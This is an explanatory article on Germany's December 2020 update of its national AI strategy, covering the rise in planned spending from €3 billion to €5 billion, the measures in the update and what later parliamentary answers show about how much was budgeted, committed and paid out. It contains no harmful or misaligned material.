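# Germany's December 2020 AI strategy update and its €5 billion commitment

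## How the December 2020 update came about

On 2 December 2020, the German federal cabinet adopted an update (*Fortschreibung*) of its 2018 national AI strategy. The update confirmed that planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 would rise from €3 billion to €5 billion, and it put new emphasis on pandemic control, sustainability and international networking. The governing coalition parties had already agreed on the extra €2 billion on 3 June 2020, as item 43 of a package to counter the economic slump of the first pandemic year.

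### The 2018 strategy

The cabinet adopted the original strategy on 15 November 2018. Economic affairs minister Peter Altmaier, education and research minister Anja Karliczek and labour minister Hubertus Heil had submitted it jointly, according to *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), a notice on de.digital, an official website for digital policy. Their departments are the strategy's lead ministries. Karliczek's department, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF, called the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space since 2025), ran the programmes for AI research centres and for several of the new professorships.

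The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) has three goals of equal rank. The first is to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, which would help to protect German competitiveness. The second is to ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly and for the good of society. The third is to anchor AI in society ethically, legally, culturally and institutionally, through public dialogue and active policy. Two days before the strategy was adopted, Chancellor Angela Merkel put the first goal more bluntly, saying in an interview that Germany and Europe "must be the leaders in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the government's *AI – a brand for Germany*). The ministries used "AI" to mean systems that solve specific problems, such as pattern recognition, robotics or software that models expert knowledge, and not machines with the general intellectual powers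 of a human being.

The goals led to twelve fields of action, ranging from research and start-ups to standards and the use of AI in public administration. The government set numerical targets for a few of its promises. It wanted at least 100 additional AI professorships and a national network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs (funded partnerships that bring AI research into use in one field). It also wanted "AI trainers" to contact at least 1,000 companies a year, and aimed to start 50 flagship applications for the environment and the climate. Many of the other promises were to expand, promote or further develop something without saying by how much, which makes them hard to check afterwards.

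The federal government intended to provide "around €3 billion" for all this up to and including 2025. The 2019 federal budget included a first €500 million for 2019 and the following years. The government expected this money to attract at least the same amount from business, science and the *Länder* (Germany's sixteen states), though nobody had committed to providing it. On the eve of the strategy's adoption, Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, was already asking for more concrete measures (Bitkom (2018)).

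### How a strategy turns into money

A cabinet strategy is a political programme that sets goals for ministries but does not give them money to spend. Only the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can do that, and it votes on the budget one year at a time. The coalition parties follow this procedure in their own agreements. In August 2020, the Koalitionsausschuss (2020), the committee in which their leaders settle joint policy, decided to implement a separate €10 billion investment fund for future technologies and asked the government to prepare the necessary parliamentary decisions as part of drawing up the budget.

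Once parliament has voted, each ministry runs its own programmes. The government described this arrangement in November 2020 in its answer to a *Kleine Anfrage*, a set of written questions from a Bundestag group that the government must answer in writing. It wrote that each ministry is responsible for monitoring and controlling its own spending measures under the general budget rules. Calculating a total for the AI strategy therefore means adding up figures from many departments. BMBF sent the answer on behalf of the whole government, which suggests it was prominent among the three lead ministries, but it did not control the other two ministries' budgets. It also could not create professorships alone, because universities come under the federal states (*Länder*).

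Public money is planned, budgeted, committed and then paid out, and the amounts at each stage can differ greatly. Suppose the government announces €100 million for AI in hospitals over five years. This money is *planned*, and a later government or a tight budget can cut it. Parliament then puts €20 million into the first year's budget. This money is *budgeted*, and the health ministry may now spend it. The ministry invites applications and signs grant agreements worth €15 million. During the year, the hospitals hire staff, buy equipment and claim €4 million, which is *paid out*. The other €11 million in grants is *committed*, meaning that the state owes it under the agreements but has not yet paid it. The remaining €5 million in the year's budget has not been assigned to any project.

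In this example, a minister could truthfully cite €100 million and an auditor €4 million for the same programme in the same year. Such a gap does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong, since research grants usually run for several years and are paid out as the work proceeds. But a figure for AI spending is of little use unless the reader knows which stage of funding it refers to.

Members of parliament have also confused planned funding with approved funding. *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, a February 2021 parliamentary question by Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz of the right-wing AfD group, describes the original €3 billion as already approved (*bewilligt*). The 2018 strategy had only stated an intention to provide the money, as the same question correctly says a few lines earlier.

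### From the interim report to the stimulus package

On 15 November 2019, a year after first adopting the strategy, the government published an interim report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*. It is mostly a list of measures, sorted by field of action, with the ministry responsible for each. Nine ministries and the federal commissioner for culture appear in it, so the work had spread well beyond the three lead ministries.

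The research ministry (BMBF) planned to double funding by 2022 for the existing AI centres of excellence, which comprise five university-based centres and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Since the strategy came out, it had also published 15 new funding schemes for basic research and applications such as autonomous driving and IT security. The economics ministry had chosen 16 platform projects from more than 130 ideas in an innovation competition, and 33 AI trainers had been working in its advice centres for small and medium-sized firms since June.

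According to the report, 30 of the planned 100 professorships were being advertised worldwide. A new Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for leading AI researchers from abroad was to provide up to 30 posts by 2024. A government chart from November 2020 lists the other sources: some 30 posts at the AI centres of excellence, at least 30 through a tenure-track programme for younger academics, and at least 10 through other initiatives (Bundesregierung (2020)). Some of these programmes also covered subjects other than AI.

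The interim report describes a good deal of activity but gives no euro amount for any measure, so readers in 2019 could not tell how much of the first €500 million had been spent. Members of the liberal FDP later objected, in the parliamentary question that BMBF answered in November 2020, that the government had also not set criteria in advance for judging the results.

The 2018 strategy called for a revision at the beginning of 2020, and the interim report listed a first update among the three lead ministries' next steps. By spring 2020, the pandemic had reduced output and put seven million people on short-time work, and the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats was negotiating an economic rescue.

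The result was the Koalitionsausschuss' *Corona-Folgen bekämpfen, Wohlstand sichern, Zukunftsfähigkeit stärken* (2020), a decision of 3 June in 57 numbered items. The first part was conventional stimulus, led by a temporary €20 billion cut in value-added tax. The second was a Future Package (*Zukunftspaket*) of more than €50 billion for technology, climate and health. The Bundesregierung (2020) explained in a video podcast three days later that the stimulus had to take effect in 2020 and 2021, while the Future Package was to run for longer.

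Under item 43, the coalition would raise "planned investments" in AI up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion. Besides topping up existing programmes, the money was meant mainly to buy more supercomputers and give AI developers access to data they could not yet reach, in real time where necessary. The coalition also wanted to strengthen the AI centres of excellence for the long term, connect them with regional firms through application hubs, and offer top researchers conditions among the best in the world. The one-paragraph item does not break the money down by year or ministry.

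AI was one of several technologies the coalition funded through the Future Package that summer, and it was far from the largest item. It received €2 billion, roughly 4 percent of the package. Quantum technologies received the same amount, as did 5G and 6G development. The national hydrogen strategy received €7 billion, with another €2 billion for hydrogen partnerships abroad.

In her April 2021 speech to the Bundestag on the AI update, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek*, Karliczek (2021) said she had pressed for a Future Package alongside the stimulus to ensure substantial investment in key technologies. She may have overstated her role, as ministers tend to do, and she was defending the government's record against the opposition. But her claim fits item 43, much of which concerns things that BMBF already funded.

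The June decision moved money only into the first of the four stages. The governing parties knew this, as *Zukunft gestalten* (2020), a CDU/CSU fact sheet of 8 June, described a €130 billion package on which decisions would follow in the coming weeks. The next step was the government's supplementary budget, which critics in the Deutscher Bundestag complained in a motion worked mainly in the short term and lacked a view of the future. Other members asked in a parliamentary question how much the government meant to make available in 2020 and 2021 for individual items of the Future Package, including item 43 (Deutscher Bundestag). The question was important because a promise that runs to 2025 can put most of its money in the last years.

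### Expert forums, study commission and cabinet

While the coalition dealt with the funding, the ministries worked on the text of the update. They drew on seven expert forums with people from business, science, politics and society. The forums covered research, the transfer of research into use, Industry 4.0 (digitally networked factories), mobility, healthcare and long-term care, environmental and climate protection, and rules for a human-centred use of AI at work and in society (German Federal Government, 2020). The experts commented on progress, pointed out new developments and recommended further steps.

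Their main message was that AI needed to be used in far more fields. The government presented this advice alongside a survey for the economics ministry, in which only about six percent of companies used AI. Among those that did, 30 percent had vacancies for AI staff in 2019, and 43 percent of these positions stayed empty. The government's figures on research were better, with Germany fifth in the world by number of AI publications, but other countries were expanding quickly.

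The Bundestag's study commission on AI (an *Enquete-Kommission*, in which members of parliament sit with outside experts) had begun work in September 2018, before the first strategy existed. Its task was to examine the effects of AI on society, the economy and work, and to identify where the state should act. Earlier in 2020, the government had said that it was following the commission's work closely and that all existing reports would feed into the update (Bundesregierung). The final report came out in October, and the Bundestag finished debating it on 5 November.

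Six days later, in BMBF's answer to the FDP's questions, the government said that it had already taken the commission's results into account and that the cabinet would adopt the update soon. The timetable left little time for a long report to reshape the text, so any influence the commission had probably came earlier, while it was still meeting. The 2020 update states that the government was including relevant input from the commission in all fields of action. In February 2021, AfD members asked where in the text this input appeared.

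The FDP members had asked whether the government planned clear benchmarks for the extra €2 billion. In the same November answer, the government replied that it had still not decided on the design of the AI measures in the June package.

In November 2020, before the update, the federal government and the *Länder* approved another part of the programme, joint funding for AI in higher education. The four-year scheme offered up to €2 million to a single university and up to €5 million to a group of universities, according to the science news service idw.

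The cabinet adopted the update on 2 December 2020. Industry associations responded within hours, including Bitkom (2020) and the internet industry's association eco (2020), which noted that the increase from €3 billion to €5 billion would come from the stimulus funds. At the presentation of an AI research hub in Baden-Württemberg shortly afterwards, Merkel also mentioned the update separately from the €2 billion that the government had promised in the Future Package (Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg).

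The 2020 update largely repeats item 43's list of uses for the €2 billion, which includes supercomputers, data pools and application hubs. The government added that an "overall concept" for allocating the sum was still being drafted. It also said that ministries would have to offset any needs beyond the €5 billion with full and permanent savings elsewhere in the budget.

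## What the strategy document promised

The 2020 update runs to about thirty pages and groups the government's plans into five fields, compared with twelve in the 2018 strategy. "Minds" covers training and recruiting AI specialists, from school pupils to professors. "Research" includes research centres, supercomputers and funding for subjects such as health and the climate. "Transfer and application" covers the use of AI in companies, hospitals and public authorities, including the police and the armed forces. The "regulatory framework" covers laws, technical standards and safety testing, and "society" covers public participation, culture and basic knowledge of AI for everyone.

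The annex to the German Federal Government's update contains 87 bullet points with measures for "the coming years". Of these, 37 are on transfer and application, 28 on research, nine each on minds and the regulatory framework, and four on society. These counts are a poor guide to spending, because one bullet point may cover a supercomputer and another an annual conference.

Unlike the 2019 interim report, the update does not assign each measure to a ministry. It attributes nearly every plan to "the Federal Government". The Foreign Office, with two projects, is the only ministry named in the annex. To identify the research ministry's (BMBF's) part, readers have to match the measures with funding calls and decisions published elsewhere.

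### Pandemic control

The government expected AI to help forecast epidemics, model their course and develop vaccines. An epidemic model uses data such as case numbers and contacts between people to calculate how an outbreak would develop under different conditions. Health authorities can then compare the likely effects of, for example, closing schools and cancelling large events before doing either.

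The government planned to expand an existing funding programme, "computational life sciences", with a focus on AI for infection epidemiology. It also announced a new funding initiative for AI systems that assist medical staff and predict epidemics. Other plans were less specific, such as supporting AI in drug research and improving the exchange of patient data during a pandemic while protecting privacy.

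The most concrete health measure was the Digital Health Progress Hubs. University hospitals in the BMBF-funded Medical Informatics Initiative had worked on ways to share and analyse patient data for research and treatment. The hubs would test these methods in ordinary care, starting with fields such as cancer and infectious diseases. The settings include general practices, smaller hospitals and rehabilitation clinics, according to the initiative's *Enhance regional care and strengthen data-driven research*.

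The idea for the hubs predates December 2020. In its November answer to the FDP, the Bundesregierung mentioned a guideline for AI application hubs in healthcare, which it published on 28 February 2020, before Germany's first lockdown. A March 2020 funding newsletter from the Universität Hohenheim already lists BMBF's call for the Progress Hubs. The newsletter also lists BMBF's programme for innovation in higher education through AI and big data, and the agriculture ministry's funding for AI in farming, food and rural areas. Both calls reappear almost word for word in the annex. The Bundesregierung (2019) had already described the agriculture scheme in the interim report.

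The strategy update includes a bullet point about funding AI "to tackle epidemic crises with an innovation competition". The economics ministry had already been running an AI innovation competition since 25 January 2019. The first call was open to all topics. The second, in February 2020, focused on the data infrastructure GAIA-X, and the third, in May 2020, was for AI to manage crises. In total, 170 consortia applied. By November, the ministry was funding 20 large projects from the competition, each with a budget of more than €10 million, and reviewers were still assessing the crisis proposals.

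The third call aimed to make the economy more resilient and protect the population's health, according to a brochure from the economics ministry (BMWi). Its full theme was infectious disease and "other crises threatening the economy", according to *AI for crisis management* (2021), a notice from DLR Projektträger, the agency that administered the call. Four projects later started under it, on topics such as bottlenecks in supply networks and decisions in emergency control rooms, so the competition was broader than the bullet point suggests.

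The competition probably did not result from the extra €2 billion that the coalition agreed on in June. The economics ministry had issued the call before then. In November, the government expected to fund about four crisis projects "with the available funds", although it had not yet decided on the AI measures in the June package.

The government wrote openly in the update that many measures were already under way, and it headed the annex "next steps in the implementation". So anyone who reads the 87 points as a list of what the additional money would buy will overestimate how much was new.

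### Sustainability

The government planned both to use AI to protect the environment and to limit the environmental damage that AI itself causes.

The strategy update planned to continue and expand the environment ministry's (BMU) funding for flagship projects (*KI-Leuchttürme*), with a new emphasis on climate protection and on AI that uses fewer resources. This plan built on the digital agenda for environmental policy that the ministry had presented on 2 March 2020. The BMU's *Förderrichtlinie für Maßnahmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the October 2021 guideline for the flagship projects, treats funding for innovation as a main instrument of that agenda.

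The application hub for recycling was a more specific plan. Its researchers would use AI at several points in the life of a plastic product. They would help designers make products that are easier to recycle, and smart sensors and tracking technology would improve collection and sorting. The government hoped that manufacturers would then use more recycled plastic and that less plastic would end up in the environment. It also wanted German firms to keep their technological lead in recycling.

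The third plan was an "Application Lab for AI and Big Data". Federal and state environmental authorities collect large amounts of data from satellites, sensors and measurements on the ground. The lab would use AI to find changes and patterns in these data, for example in ecosystems or energy consumption, and help the authorities develop measures and enforce environmental law.

The strategy gives AI's own environmental footprint an unusual amount of space for a technology strategy of 2020. Training and running AI systems takes electricity and hardware, and the government admitted that it lacked good data on how much. It planned to commission a systematic analysis of how much carbon dioxide AI could save, taking rebound effects into account. A rebound effect occurs when a gain in efficiency leads people to use more of something. For example, if route-planning software cuts fuel use per delivery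 by 10 percent, but cheaper delivery leads customers to order 15 percent more often, total fuel use rises by about 3.5 percent.

The government also wanted to fund energy-saving chips, develop a method for assessing AI's environmental impact and create a "Sustainable AI" brand. BMBF had already begun some of this work. It started a competition on energy-saving electronics for universities and research institutes on 6 May 2020, according to edacentrum's *BMBF-Innovationswettbewerb „Elektronik für energiesparsame IKT“*, a notice from a chip-design network. An earlier BMBF competition, for an energy-efficient AI system, had drawn 27 proposals since 2019 and was still funding eleven consortia at the end of 2020.

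The government set no target for AI's energy use or for how much AI should cut emissions. The only dated climate goal in the text is a climate-neutral federal administration by 2030, with AI in a supporting role.

### European and international networking

Most of the networking plans continued existing partnerships. The government gave priority to cooperation with France, Canada and Japan. It wanted to connect the German AI centres with French institutes in a network that other European countries could join, and it planned joint industrial research with Canada on digitally networked factories. It also intended to open a contact point in Silicon Valley, mainly for German ministries and institutions, and to support Smart Africa, an alliance that was drafting recommendations on AI regulation for 30 African countries.

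The government also promised to support the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum Germany had helped found in June 2020, and to take part in work on AI rules at the EU, the Council of Europe and the OECD. These commitments cost little compared with a supercomputer, and much of their success depends on other governments.

### Research centres and supercomputers

The largest plans in the research field were for institutions that need funding every year. The government wanted to link the six AI centres of excellence (DFKI and the university centres in Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Dortmund/Sankt Augustin, Munich and Tübingen) with new application hubs. It kept the 2018 target of at least twelve centres and hubs in total. It also promised permanent funding for the five university centres if they passed a scientific evaluation.

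A research centre funded by project grants can usually offer its staff only temporary contracts and has to apply again when the grant runs out. With a permanent budget, it can plan decades ahead and compete for researchers who want a secure post.

The decisive step here also came before the update, on 13 November 2020, when the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where federal and state ministers agree on shared research funding, approved an agreement for the five centres. Karliczek chaired the conference at the time. According to the GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), permanent funding would begin on 1 January 2022 for centres that passed an evaluation, and the federal government and the host state would each pay half.

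The government believed that AI had spread mainly because large amounts of computing power had become available. It therefore wanted to work with the *Länder* concerned to speed up the expansion of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing to exascale capability, or at least a billion billion calculations a second. The Gauss Centre unites the national centres in Stuttgart, Jülich and Garching near Munich. The government wanted the expansion to allow for future peaks in demand from AI, save energy and give industry access.

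Most universities do not need a machine of this size for everyday research. The government planned a second layer of computers for them under the name NHR. In the German original (Bundesregierung, 2020), this stands for *Nationales Hochleistungsrechnen*, or "national high-performance computing", and means a network of university computing centres open to users from all over Germany. The English version of the update translates it as "National Supercomputing Centre", which suggests a single site.

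The GWK had admitted the first eight centres to this network on the same day in November, according to its announcement *Förderung von acht Rechenzentren im Rahmen des Nationalen Hochleistungsrechnens beschlossen* (2020). They are in Aachen, Berlin, Darmstadt, Dresden, Erlangen, Göttingen, Karlsruhe and Paderborn, and their funding normally runs for ten years, according to the Gauß-Allianz's *Infobrief Nr. 86* (2020), a newsletter for the German supercomputing community.

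The government also planned to connect these computers to GAIA-X, a European project for sharing data. Companies and institutions in GAIA-X keep their data with different providers instead of in a central warehouse, and common technical rules let them exchange data and services securely. More than 500 people from 300 companies and other organisations were working on it, according to an infographic the government issued with the update. With the connection, a machine builder could perhaps share sensor data through GAIA-X and train a fault-detection model on a public supercomputer. The government described the link only as a bridge to commercial use and did not explain how it would work.

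### Which promises can be checked

The table sorts the main promises into those with a clear test and those that could count as kept or broken depending on who is judging.

| Promise | How to check it | What the government left open |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new AI professorships | Count the appointments | The final deadline and which posts count |
| At least twelve centres and hubs | Count the institutions | The deadline and which hubs count |
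| Permanent funding for five university centres | See whether each centre receives it | The result of the evaluation |
| Exascale capability at the Gauss Centre | Measure the computer's speed | The date and the site |
| Recycling hub, environmental data laboratory, Silicon Valley contact point | See whether each one exists | Size and opening date |
| More research on AI's environmental impact | Compare research before and after | How much more |
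| A "globally leading" European AI network | No agreed test | Leading in what, and compared with whom |

Even the numerical promises are harder to check than they look. The federal government takes no part in advertising or filling university chairs, and in November 2020 it told the FDP that it had no information on the status of the advertisements. It expected universities to fill the 30 Humboldt professorships by the end of October 2024, but its only timeframe for the programme as a whole was several years, depending on the budget. The tenure-track programme has no subject quotas, so the share of its posts in AI depended on what universities chose to advertise.

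It is also unclear which professorships count as additional. One of the first two Humboldt AI professors, in Tübingen, had won an award in the foundation's general programme, and the selection committee confirmed it under the AI programme after that programme officially started. Germany might well have made this appointment without an AI strategy.

The twelve centres and hubs raise a similar problem. Six centres already existed, so the government needed at least six hubs. It treated the healthcare hubs as AI application hubs in its November answer, and in the update it planned additional innovation centres for smart mobility as part of the same network. With a generous definition, it could easily reach twelve by counting programmes that individual ministries wanted anyway.

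The update omits two targets from 2018, for 50 flagship applications for the environment and for AI trainers to contact at least 1,000 companies a year. The trainers had made more than 3,400 direct contacts by November 2020, so the government could have raised their target, but it promised only to expand the programme. The numbers it kept, for professorships and for centres and hubs, are in the main text and not in the annex. None of the 87 bullet points contains a numerical target.

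Dates are almost as rare, with only two bullet points containing a year. One is about health projects that run until 2023, and the other is about improving a network for regulatory test spaces "in 2020", although the cabinet adopted the text just four weeks before that year ended. The lack of dates made it hard to tell when a measure was late. In *Germany's updated AI strategy*, the law firm Freshfields doubted that the government could act quickly, because the measures needed a lot of time and resources while the course of the pandemic remained uncertain.

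About twenty bullet points are promises to expand, intensify or strengthen something that already existed. Most give no amount, so a small increase would be enough to keep them. No result would clearly satisfy the most ambitious aims. In her April 2021 speech on the update, Karliczek said she wanted Germany to become the most attractive place in the world for AI research. She also said that in key technologies "the number two no longer earns any money", which, taken literally, would make almost every country's AI policy a failure.

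The government had the means to set better targets. It was collecting indicators on the use of AI in companies, AI in university teaching, scientific publications and public attitudes, and it planned to publish the first indicators on AI in work and society in 2021. But it did not say what values it wanted these indicators to reach. If the share of companies using AI had risen from six to eight percent by 2025, the update would have provided no standard for judging whether that was a success. Bitkom pointed out the lack of targets on the day the government adopted the update.

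### Measures without prices

The government attached no sum to any individual measure in the main text or the annex. It covered the financing of the whole strategy in one three-sentence paragraph.

In the first sentence, the government wrote that many measures were already under way and that their costs were part of the current *Finanzplan*, its own projection for several years. The English version has "financial budget", which is misleading because it sounds as if parliament had already budgeted the later years' funds, when they were only planned.

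The government called the extra €2 billion "available", but the coalition had only agreed on the sum, and the government was still drafting the plan for dividing it. Readers of the update in December 2020 could not have worked out how much each ministry would receive, or when.

Some of the measures understandably have no price, since nobody can cost a research programme before deciding what it will fund. The government already had figures for others. In the agreement of 13 November, it had set its contribution to the five university centres at up to €50 million a year, but it left that amount out of the update.

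The third sentence requires ministries to offset any further needs with savings elsewhere. If the recycling hub cost €10 million more than its share of the AI money, for instance, the responsible ministry would have to cut another programme by the same amount. This gave ministries a reason to describe existing work as AI policy and to be careful with new commitments, especially permanent ones such as the university centres, whose costs would continue after the €5 billion plan ended in 2025.

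## What budget records show about the €5 billion

The federal budget does not list the €5 billion on a single line. The ministries received the money in different years and combined it with other funds, so members of the Bundestag had to ask the government what had happened to it. The government's written answers, from 2019 to 2025, are the best available record.

The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), who had led the government in 2020 but were by then in opposition, asked how much of the €5 billion had been spent. The federal government replied in March 2024 that it had so far provided €3.5 billion for the AI strategy for 2018 to 2025, on top of the ministries' ordinary budgets (Bundesregierung, 2024). Of this, it had paid out about €1.97 billion and had committed, but not yet paid, slightly more than €1.04 billion.

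### From €5 billion to €3.5 billion

| Source of the money | Promised by 2020 | Additional funds provided by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | €3 billion | €1.5 billion (€500 million each in the 2019, 2020 and 2021 budgets) |
| Future Package, item 43 | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| Total | €5 billion | €3.5 billion |

The Future Package money reached the budget in full. The €1.5 billion gap comes entirely from the earlier promise of €3 billion. That promise would have taken six yearly tranches of €500 million, but the government lists only three.

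The FDP raised this problem in December 2019, a year before the update. In *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Brandenburg, Sattelberger and colleagues pointed out that the government had released only €500 million up to 2022, spread over twelve ministries, and asked how it would finance the other €2.5 billion. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, one of the FDP members who signed the question, later became research minister. Her ministry sent the March 2024 answer, which does not explain the gap.

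The closest thing to an official explanation is the government's February 2019 reply to the Greens, who had asked how the €3 billion would be divided between years, and between additional and ongoing measures. The government said that it could settle both only in later budgets, and that the sum would include research money counting towards Germany's target of spending 3.5 percent of GDP on research and development (Bundesregierung, 2019). This reply left the government free to count existing programmes towards the €3 billion.

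On this reading, the ministries may have spent the other €1.5 billion from their ordinary budgets. The government wrote in the 2020 update that the costs of many measures were already in its financial plan, which supports this reading. If so, the €5 billion was never all extra money, although the FDP members had understood the original €3 billion to be extra.

Another possible explanation is that the government dropped the later tranches. The third tranche was in the 2021 budget, the last before a new coalition took office. The words "so far" in the March 2024 answer allowed for more money, but the total had not changed since November 2023. The first explanation has better support because the government said in advance that it might count ongoing work, though no published figure shows how much it counted.

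### Money committed and money paid out

Payments started slowly partly because only €50 million of the first tranche was available for spending in 2019. The other €450 million consisted of commitment authorisations (*Verpflichtungsermächtigungen*), which allow a ministry to sign agreements now and pay in later years. Parliament had also blocked the whole tranche until the ministries agreed on an overall plan for using it, and in February 2019 they were still working on one.

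Until then, the lead ministries had to rely on AI money in their own budgets. For 2019, this came to €61.5 million at the research ministry (BMBF), €29.9 million at the economics ministry and less than €1 million at the labour ministry, according to the federal government.

Later figures show how the additional funds moved through the system:

| Date | Paid out | Committed, not yet paid | Paid out and committed |
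|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | €1.28 billion | not given | not given |
| October 2023 | €1.57 billion | €1.25 billion | €2.82 billion |
| March 2024 | €1.97 billion | €1.04 billion | €3.01 billion |
| June 2024 | not given | not given | €3.38 billion (probable meaning) |

The May 2023 figure comes from the German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2023), which compared it with the promised €5 billion. The government had spent 26 percent of that total, or 37 percent of the €3.5 billion in additional funds. The 37 percent figure is the better guide to how quickly ministries were using the money they had, while the 26 percent figure better shows how far the government was from its public promise.

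The October figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), another answer to the CDU/CSU. The group had asked specifically about the AI money from the Future Package, but the government gave figures for the entire €3.5 billion, so the answer doesn't show how much of the €2 billion added in 2020 had been paid out by then.

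Between October 2023 and March 2024, payments rose by €400 million while outstanding commitments fell by about €210 million, as one would expect when grants mature and ministries pay old ones faster than they sign new ones. In March 2024, around €490 million of the additional funds was still neither paid out nor committed.

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that €3.38 billion "had been directed towards specific projects" by June 2024. This figure almost certainly combines paid-out and committed funds. If it covered only payments, the ministries would have paid out €1.4 billion in about three months, after taking five years to pay out the first €1.97 billion. If it includes commitments, ministries had found projects for 97 percent of the additional money by mid-2024, but some of those projects still had years to run.

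From May 2023 to March 2024, ministries paid out an average of roughly €69 million a month. At that pace, total payments would have reached about €3.4 billion by the end of 2025. This projection is rough because later budget decisions or delayed projects could have slowed payments, but it suggests that most of the additional funds were on course to be spent, several years after the government announced them.

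The Humboldt professorships for AI researchers from abroad show how long such payments take. BMBF spent €0.12 million on them in 2019 and €1.57 million in 2020, and in late 2023 it expected to spend €12.47 million that year. In December 2025, the government put the total for 2020 to 2025 at about €45 million and planned about €40 million more for 2026 to 2031 (Bundesregierung, 2025). Nearly half of the prize money is therefore due to be paid after the period for which the government promised the €5 billion.

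### How the ministries shared the money

The clearest breakdown by ministry covers the third tranche, in the 2021 budget. It appears in *Digitalpolitischer Bundeshaushalt 2021* (2021), the German government's answer to the Greens.

| Ministry or office | Third tranche, € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research (BMBF) | 150 | 30.0% |
| Economic affairs | 132 | 26.4% |
| Labour | 78 | 15.6% |
| Health | 38 | 7.6% |
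| Transport | 30 | 6.0% |
| Environment | 25 | 5.0% |
| Interior | 22 | 4.4% |
| Agriculture | 15.5 | 3.1% |
| Family affairs | 4 | 0.8% |
| Development | 4 | 0.8% |
| Commissioner for culture | 2 | 0.4% |
| Total | 500.5 | 100% |

BMBF received the largest share of the tranche, 30 percent, which was slightly more than the economics ministry received. The three lead ministries together received 72 percent. The government listed the finance and justice ministries as receiving nothing and left out the defence ministry, although the 2020 update also covered AI in the armed forces.

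The health ministry's €38 million came from the original €3 billion, so it does not show how the government divided the money it added during the pandemic. The sum looks small given the emphasis on pandemic control, but BMBF funded much of the health research itself.

In the same question, the Greens had asked who would benefit from the extra €2 billion. The government referred them to a table of individual budget lines and gave no totals by ministry in the answer itself. The OECD later noted that details of how the €3.5 billion was allocated across ministries or areas were "not explicitly provided". The answers from 2019, 2023 and 2024 also lack a full breakdown of the first two tranches.

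BMBF reported in its AI Action Plan (BMBF 2023) that it had received the largest part of the dedicated AI funds, "a good third". If this refers to the €3.5 billion, it comes to at least €1.17 billion. Since BMBF got only 30 percent of the third tranche, it must have received more than a third of the remaining money.

### The research ministry's €1.6 billion

BMBF published the full Action Plan on 7 November 2023. It described the plan as an update of its own contribution to the government's AI strategy, and hoped other ministries would join in developing the strategy further. BMBF had 50 AI measures running and wanted to add at least 20. It also announced that it would invest more than €1.6 billion in AI during the legislative period that had begun in 2021. The plan gives this overview of its AI budget:

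| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| € million | 17.4 | 20.5 | 41.9 | 85.7 | 120.2 | 280.4 | 427.2 | 483.3 |
| Status | spent | spent | spent | spent | spent | spent | planned | planned |

The amounts for 2022 to 2024 add up to only €1.19 billion. The CDU/CSU asked about a similar difference in the short version BMBF had released in August. The federal government replied that the €1.6 billion included money already paid out, money committed to specific AI measures, and both spending and commitment authorisations in the 2024 draft budget. The remaining €400 million or so is therefore presumably mainly commitments that would fall due after 2024. The government also made the total conditional on funds being available.

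BMBF's plan gives the €1.6 billion as a total for the whole legislative period, but some later reports present it as a single year's spending. Digital Watch's *Germany invests €1.6 billion in AI but profits remain uncertain* (2025), for example, reports this amount for AI "in 2025 alone". Tatsachen über Deutschland's *Artificial intelligence* correctly gives the period as running until the 2025 election.

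Digital Watch also repeats BMBF's statement that its AI budget had grown more than twentyfold since 2017, when it was €17.4 million. The €427.2 million planned for 2023 is about 25 times that amount. A yearly budget of €1.6 billion would be 92 times as much, which fits the statement less well. When BMBF announced the sum, the government could not yet give any figures for 2025.

The twentyfold growth calls for some caution because BMBF changed what it counted. Until 2022, it reported only its share of the additional funds. For the Action Plan, it also included projects that were clearly connected with AI but that it paid for from other money. The Bundesregierung acknowledged that this made the figures for 2022 only partly comparable with those from 2023 onwards. BMBF was certainly spending much more on AI than in 2017, but some of the increase after 2022 may be older projects that it had not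 previously counted.

In November 2023, the AI association KI Bundesverband (2023) complained that BMBF had published a single table of yearly totals, ten weeks after first presenting the plan. Without a breakdown by measure, the association could not rule out that the AI budget contained projects whose main connection with AI was unclear. It did not name any such projects, so this remains a suspicion. But BMBF itself decided which projects had a clear enough connection, and outsiders could not check those decisions from the table.

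### Two counts of the same money

The government's second count, which covered all ministries, used a method similar to BMBF's wider one. In February 2024, the AfD asked how much the government had invested in AI since the start of the legislative period. The government reported €1.54 billion for the 2022 and 2023 budget years. For 2024, ministries had so far committed €836 million to specific AI projects.

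The government could assign only part of this money to the categories the AfD had asked about. In 2022 and 2023, €730 million clearly went to research funding, €209 million to start-ups and smaller companies, €182 million to infrastructure and €28 million to professorships. That leaves €391 million, or a quarter of the total, without a category. For 2024 the unassigned part was €360 million out of €836 million, or 43 percent.

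These totals cannot be added to the €3.5 billion because they include much of the same money. In BMBF's 2024 budget, for example, €232.8 million of the €483.3 million planned for AI came from the Future Package. That €232.8 million is part of both the €3.5 billion in additional funds and BMBF's €1.6 billion. Once BMBF committed it to projects, it also counted towards the €836 million.

If BMBF runs a €10 million project on AI in medicine and pays €6 million from the additional funds and €4 million from its ordinary research budget, the narrow count includes €6 million and the wide count €10 million. Adding the two counts would give €16 million for a project that cost €10 million. Adding the national totals of €3.5 billion, €1.54 billion and €836 million in the same way would give almost €5.9 billion and might lead someone to conclude that the government had exceeded its promise.

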